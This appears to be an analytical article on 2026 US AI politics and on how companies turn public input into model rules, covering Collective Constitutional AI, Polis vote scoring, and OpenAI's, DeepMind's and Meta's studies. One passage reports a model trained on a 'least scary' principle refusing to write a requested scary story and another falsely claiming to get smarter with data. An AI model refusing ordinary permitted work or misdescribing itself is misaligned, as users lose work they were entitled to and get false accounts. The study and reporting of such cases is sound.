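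Trump rejected the AI slowdown that CEOs had called for within two days, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. He later called the companies' concerns a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world. David Sacks, his former adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks added that any company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission.

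Ortutay and Sanders report that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, which put the public closer to the companies than to the president. A Reuters poll published in October found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. The public may not have shared Amodei's reasons, since a person can want AI to slow down to protect her job without having an opinion about swarms of agents.

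Trump's stated reasons, that the danger was false and that slowing down would hand the lead to China, do not depend on any belief about voters. He does care about some dangers from AI. In June his administration barred two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The evidence therefore best fits the explanation that he disagrees with the warnings, though a president whose economy depends on AI investment also has a strong interest in disbelieving them.

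Congress is different because many of its members said that something should be done. But in late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Members may have known what the public wanted and still done little, because few voters rank AI among their top issues. A senator who guessed that few people would punish inaction on AI safety was probably right.

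Democrats won control of Congress in November. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes plans for bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced systems and company liability for harm. These plans are closer to what polls show people want than the Republican agenda was. Trump can veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the agenda gap could persist even if most members understand public opinion.

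### When experts know of dangers that most people don't

Governments sometimes have good reason to depart from the public's priorities. Before 2020 few voters would have named a pandemic as their main worry, but a government that had stockpiled masks anyway would have served them well. AI company staff can test unreleased models, and some dangers may appear in those tests long before they affect anyone's life. Edmund Burke made the general argument in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his effort. Acting on a neglected danger may also be consistent with what people want, since many people worry about dangers they don't rank first.

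The first democratic objection to deferring to experts is that it is unclear which ones to trust. Amodei and Jensen Huang both know far more about AI than most voters, but they disagree sharply about the danger, and both have money at stake. Technical knowledge helps in estimating how likely a disaster is, but it can't settle how much risk people should accept in return for better medicines or faster growth, or who should bear the losses. If a government may set aside public priorities because experts know better, it can also ignore people who fear for their jobs on the same grounds.

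Officials need a stronger case for overriding a public concern than for adding one of their own. At Bletchley, governments gave time to dangers that few people ranked first. Nobody lost a legal protection as a result, though governments could have given that time to jobs or personal data. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would have taken away rules that most people wanted to keep, so its supporters needed a much stronger case. A council also overrides public concerns when it approves a data centre despite residents' objections about electricity bills and land use, which they understand at least as well as the developer does.

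Officials who depart from public priorities can also make their decisions easier to check by publishing their reasons and saying what would prove them wrong. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" but gave no date, so no event could refute it. Amodei's forecast can be checked in September 2027, when the period it covers ends.

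## Effects on the rules written for AI models

AI companies also make rules on the public's behalf. Their staff write down how a model should behave, as a target for its training. Researchers call this value specification. The resulting document is a model constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. If a company's staff misjudge the public, they could build that mistake into millions of conversations without anyone outside the company noticing, whereas a minister who makes the same mistake still has to get a law past other politicians.

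Some companies have asked the public what the rules should be. Even then, the staff's beliefs about the public matter, because the staff decide whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers.

### From public opinion to a model's behaviour

Turning public input into model behaviour takes eight steps, and mistaken beliefs about the public can affect every one.

1. Choose the participants. Developers who think most people know too little about AI may recruit only those who follow it.
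2. Choose the question. Developers who think people mostly worry about rude or biased chatbots will ask about a chatbot's manners.
3. Supply starting statements. These show participants what sort of answer the developers expect.
4. Filter the submissions. Moderators remove what they consider irrelevant, which could include a fear they hadn't anticipated.
5. Combine the votes. Some rules favour broad agreement, and others let a large group win.
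6. Turn the result into principles. Someone has to guess what participants meant.
7. Train the model. The developers pick the practice prompts, and so the situations in which the principles matter.
8. Evaluate it. Developers tend to test for the harms they expect people to care about.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went through all eight steps in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe producing what they believe is the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

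Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. To keep out spam, they admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than reading about generative AI and discussing it, so the sample represented Americans who were already paying attention to AI.

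The instructions began "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. It labelled three as related to existential risk. None of the 21 mentioned jobs, the power of AI companies or the pace of development. In trial runs without starting statements, participants had often proposed things the team considered out of scope.

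Huang and colleagues doubt that the starting statements made much difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation. However, at least nine of the 21 starting statements reappear almost word for word in the finished constitution. People might have proposed the same things anyway, since hardly anyone objects to a rule against endorsing torture. Giving different starting statements to two random halves of the participants would have shown whether the statements affected the result.

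Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators removed about three quarters of them, including duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks. They also removed statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity, which this chatbot had no means of doing. Removing such statements is sensible, but the same rule would also exclude a statement that AI should not take people's jobs.

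### How the votes became a score

The team used Polis, an online system for large discussions, which sorts participants into groups that vote alike. In this case it found two. For each statement, the software estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees, then multiplies the estimates. Huang and colleagues give the rule only in that form. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for the estimate:

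(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the added numbers. They set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate. If four people vote and all agree, the estimate is 5/6, or 0.83, instead of 1. A "pass" counts as a vote, so a statement with 60 agreeing and 40 passing scores the same as one with 60 agreeing and 40 opposed.

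Suppose that there are two groups of 100 voters.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 60 | 70% | 81/102 × 61/102 = 0.47 |
| Second | 95 | 45 | 70% | 96/102 × 46/102 = 0.42 |

A simple count would produce a tie. The Polis rule prefers the first statement because its support is more even.

Neither statement would have got into the constitution, where the lowest score was 0.723. A statement that both groups support equally needs about 85% support in each to reach that score (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72). The score is the product of the two groups' estimated support, and neither estimate can exceed 1, so the score can't be higher than the lower estimate. Every statement that got in therefore had estimated support of at least 72% in both groups.

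When groups differ in size, the rule can give a statement a higher score if its support is uneven. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 70% of people in one group and 30% in the other. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 support a statement. If the same share of each group supports it, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, ignoring the small adjustment. If the supporters are all 30 members of the small group and 30 of the 70 in the large one, the score rises to 1 × 0.43 = 0.43, although most of the large group doesn't support the statement. The groups in the 2023 exercise were also unequal, at 708 and 386. (These add up to 1,094, which is 92 more than the reported number of participants.) The high cutoff prevented anything as strange as the paper's example, but uneven support could still have changed which statements scored just above the cutoff.

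Blair and colleagues object mainly to Polis's reliance on a single division of participants into groups. People who agree about free speech may disagree about religion, and one division can miss the second disagreement. They propose dividing participants by their votes on each statement in turn and averaging the results.

Another option is to score a statement by its support in the group that favours it least. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) points out that this rule ignores group size, so a group of ten could block something that 990 others want.

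Chance probably also decided some of the cases near the cutoff. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, an average of at most 139 per statement. If the smaller group voted in proportion to its size, it cast about 49 of those 139 votes. At 85% agreement, the margin of error for that group would then be about ten percentage points by the basic formula.

### The public's constitution beside Anthropic's

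For a fair comparison, the team wanted the new constitution to contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95. The team merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions, most of which begin "Choose the response that". In training, a model uses such instructions to choose between two answers, and developers train the final model on those choices.

About half of the concepts in the public's and Anthropic's versions of the rules overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. It had no close match for two of Anthropic's rules, that answers should be unobjectionable if shared with children and that they should not give an impression of medical authority.

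Participants brought up human control of AI. The team merged nine statements on the relationship between humans and AI into five, including one that AI should never "control, rule or lead humans". Anthropic's constitution gave the subject more space. The last 15 of its 58 principles concern threats to humanity or an AI's own goals, desires and identity. Several of these repeat each other, while the team removed repetition from the public's version, so comparing the totals would exaggerate the difference. None of the 75 public principles mentions jobs, company power or the pace of development.

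All 75 principles also counted equally, so being "most creative" had the same weight as not threatening humanity. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others, but the votes recorded how many people agreed with a statement, not how much they cared about it.

Because the rule selects for consensus, it also drops the questions on which people disagree. One rejected statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out seems fair, but users will still ask the model about taxes and vaccination, and its answers will depend on its other training, which the company controls.

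### Did the model behave differently?

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

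The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a difference between two players implies a probability of winning. A lead of 22 points gives:

1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) = 0.53

People comparing the two models would therefore find Anthropic's version more harmless about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant, and in their abstract they treat the models as equivalent, which seems fair for practical purposes.

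The drop in bias is the most impressive result, but it may simply be due to the model's instructions to be objective and to avoid answering without confidence. The bias test asks questions without enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype, so a model with those instructions should do well. The team also trained each model only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference a second attempt would reproduce.

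Some of the answers show how principles can go wrong. One public principle was "Choose the response that is least scary." Whoever proposed it may have been thinking of an AI that frightens people. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with the public constitution refused to write one, while the other model wrote it. Another principle favoured answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model with the public constitution answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data. The other model correctly explained that its knowledge didn't change during use. The public constitution also included truthfulness, but it had no rule for choosing between conflicting principles.

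The team did not directly test whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) reviewed this research and noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The team also used the same harmful practice prompts for both models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written around the public's principles might have made a larger difference.

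### OpenAI's public input

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. Around a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

Concrete examples make it easier to tell whether people really agree. Two people may both want a chatbot to be "fair" and learn that they mean different things by it only when they see an actual answer. But OpenAI chose the examples. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompts covered 12 existing principles of the Model Spec on which people could reasonably disagree. Participants could therefore disagree with how OpenAI had answered its own questions, but had little opportunity to raise other questions.

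OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The model's 80% agreement with people is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds. OpenAI points out that developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. Having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Model Spec would help test this. If it still agreed with people 78% of the time, the document would account for only two percentage points of the agreement.

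OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the study with "several other improvements" in the September 2025 version of the Model Spec. One change reworded the guidance on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular audiences.

OpenAI's discussion of the risks suggests that participants were more permissive than the company about both persuasive messages and erotica. Its reviewers considered whether permissive rules could allow mass manipulation, and OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on chatbots. These are reasonable grounds for caution. A single persuasive message looks harmless to the person rating it, and the danger comes from sending a million different ones. Still, OpenAI's staff decided which of the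 public's preferences were mistaken, and the company never showed participants the final proposals. OpenAI also says that rules with more authority are less likely to change. LLMBase, a website that summarises AI news, observes that organisations find it easier to adopt public input that already fits their values.

The public's role was still advisory in 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. They consider public criticism, feedback forms and studies like the one in 2025, among other things. No further round of public input appears in the notes on the three later updates, the last in August 2026.

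### Google DeepMind and Meta

A sample that matches the population has few members of any small minority. If a group makes up 2% of Americans, a proportional sample of 1,002 includes about 20 of its members. For *STELA* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers instead held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about how language models should behave. Such discussions can reveal concerns that a national vote would hide, but not how common those concerns are. A company also still has to decide what to do when the groups want different things.

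*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), from Meta's Community Alignment project, shows that the usual ways of collecting preferences fail to teach a model some of the things people want. The problem arises before anyone votes, when the model writes the answers to choose from. Suppose someone asks whether to move home to care for an elderly parent, and all four of the model's answers put her career first. A participant who cares most about family duty has no answer that reflects that view, so it won't appear in the data.

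The researchers therefore had models generate deliberately varied answers and used them to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. The participants supplied preferences but did not vote on any rule, and developers who use the data decide how much weight each preference gets. The researchers don't recommend that a model adopt every preference it learns.

All these projects, like the forums that Stanford runs with AI companies, come after a company has decided to build a model. The researchers in the UCL survey preferred to involve the public at that stage.

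### Fears that a model's rules cannot settle

Some of the public's main fears concern decisions by companies and governments, so a company that followed every step would still not address them. The table shows what a model's rules could do about each fear and what they leave to others.

| Fear | What a rule for the model could do | What it leaves to companies and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Require honest answers about which jobs are at risk | Whether employers replace workers, and who supports those workers |
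| Concentrated power | Make the model refuse to help someone seize power illegally | Who owns and controls the most capable models |
| Pace of development | Require a balanced account of the arguments | When a company trains and releases the next model |
| Loss of human control | Tell the model to accept correction and not seek power | Whether the training worked, and what happens if it didn't |
| Misinformation | Make the model refuse to write fake news stories | What other models write and what social media spreads |
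| Electricity bills | Very little | Where data centres go and who pays for the power |

One of OpenAI's 2025 prompts asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Hitzig and colleagues report that participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. These are good instructions for a chatbot, but a participant who expects to lose her job may care much more about whether she would get such an income, and OpenAI can't give her one by editing the Model Spec.

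A rule that went further and forbade a model to help employers replace people would be very hard to apply. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or how someone will use its work. A manager who asks for a program to process invoices might be about to dismiss three clerks, or might have been unable to hire any. If the model refused in both cases, the manager could switch to a competitor's model.

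Rules do more to address the fear of losing control, since this fear is partly about how a model behaves. Both constitutions in the 2023 experiment covered loss of control. But writing a rule doesn't ensure that the model obeys it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In March 2026 it published a set of tests covering as many of the document's statements as possible, which at least lets outsiders see where the models fall short.

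A company can also make promises about its own conduct in the same document. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or time spent on the site, which responds directly to the suspicion that technology companies exploit their users. However, OpenAI can change this commitment.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions and could do harm by distracting people from them. The method could also create a perception gap. An executive who reads that the public agrees with the company's rules 80% of the time might conclude that the public is content. But people who approve of a chatbot's answers can still distrust those who sell it, and most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

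### Asking a model instead of the public

Surveying 1,000 people takes money and time, so developers may be tempted to have a language model answer in the public's place. A developer could describe a 60-year-old nurse from Ohio, ask the model what she fears about AI, and repeat this for thousands of invented people within an hour.

OpenAI's study used a limited form of this. A model listed different points of view and wrote answers that simulated them, and participants then ranked the answers. This use is fairly safe because real people still made the choice. Its weakness is that participants can't choose a viewpoint the model didn't list, though in this study they could write their own criteria.

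Replacing the participants altogether is much riskier. One reason comes from the 2023 experiment, in which Huang and colleagues tested how closely each model's answers to political survey questions matched those of Americans. The model with the public's constitution was two to three percentage points less representative than the other model, across the political spectrum. They think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, as its principles on objectivity required. A model that behaves the way people want a chatbot to behave can therefore be a worse guide to their own opinions.

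A simulation can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *CommunityBench* (2026) checks for this by asking models to identify a community, first with data on its members' preferences and then from the text alone. If a model does nearly as well without the data, it is probably relying on surface cues, such as a typical turn of phrase, rather than the group's actual preferences.

Language models learn from text, and much of the text about the public's fears of AI comes from journalists, executives and campaigners. If those writers believe that people's fears come from science fiction, a public simulated by a language model may well repeat that belief. The developer would then mistake the writers' beliefs about what the public fears for public opinion.

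Developers can test a simulation against polls taken after the model's training data ends. Pew's age groups would make a good test, because Americans under 30 were less concerned than those aged 50 to 64 in 2023 but more concerned in 2026. A model that had learned the earlier pattern would probably have put the two groups in the wrong order, even if it got the national average right, because that average hardly changed. A simulation that passed several such tests would be useful for trying out questions before a survey. Its answers would still be forecasts of what people would say, so nobody could use them to claim that people had consented to anything.

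Even criteria written by real people predict other people's choices only moderately well. Hitzig and colleagues turned their participants' criteria into scores and tested them on new answers. When people compared two answers, they preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. A developer who checked a simulated public only against the crowd's average would overestimate how well it predicts individual people's choices.

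### Should the majority decide?

The best argument for following public preferences is that the rules have to follow somebody's preferences. If the public doesn't choose, a few hundred employees of AI companies will, and earlier surveys show that they differ from the public. People can accept a vote held on equal terms even when they dislike the result. A written constitution also makes the outcome easier to inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts this with the older method of training on the choices of paid raters, whose reasons nobody outside the company can see.

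The same paper warns that the collective process involves a kind of majority rule. The 2023 exercise required more than a simple majority, with over 70% agreement in both groups, but this protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough for the software to recognise them as a group. Suppose a rule would harm 5% of people, who all oppose it but are spread evenly across both groups. If everyone else supports the rule, its score is about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and it passes easily.

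Majorities can also be wrong about facts. If most people believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, a model that followed them would give bad medical advice. Experts should decide such questions, but much of a constitution deals with questions that expertise can't settle, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving.

Several projects try to use public input without simply adding up preferences:

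- *What are human values* (2024) tested a method in which a language model interviews people about the values behind their opinions. The researchers tried it on 500 Americans, with three deliberately divisive prompts.
- Google DeepMind (2023) proposed borrowing the "veil of ignorance" from political philosophy. People choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy, so they can't favour themselves.
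- OpenAI suggests that future models could have several sets of defaults for people with different values.

All of these still require a final decision. Interviewers have to summarise what they heard, people behind the veil may still disagree, and someone has to set limits on what users can choose.

Whether a rule should follow majority preference depends largely on whom the rule could harm. Majority preference is a good way to set a chatbot's default tone, because users who dislike it can ask for another. But it shouldn't decide whether a model may help an employer monitor workers or a stranger identify someone from a photograph, because the people who would be harmed aren't in the conversation, can't change the setting, and may be too few to win a vote.
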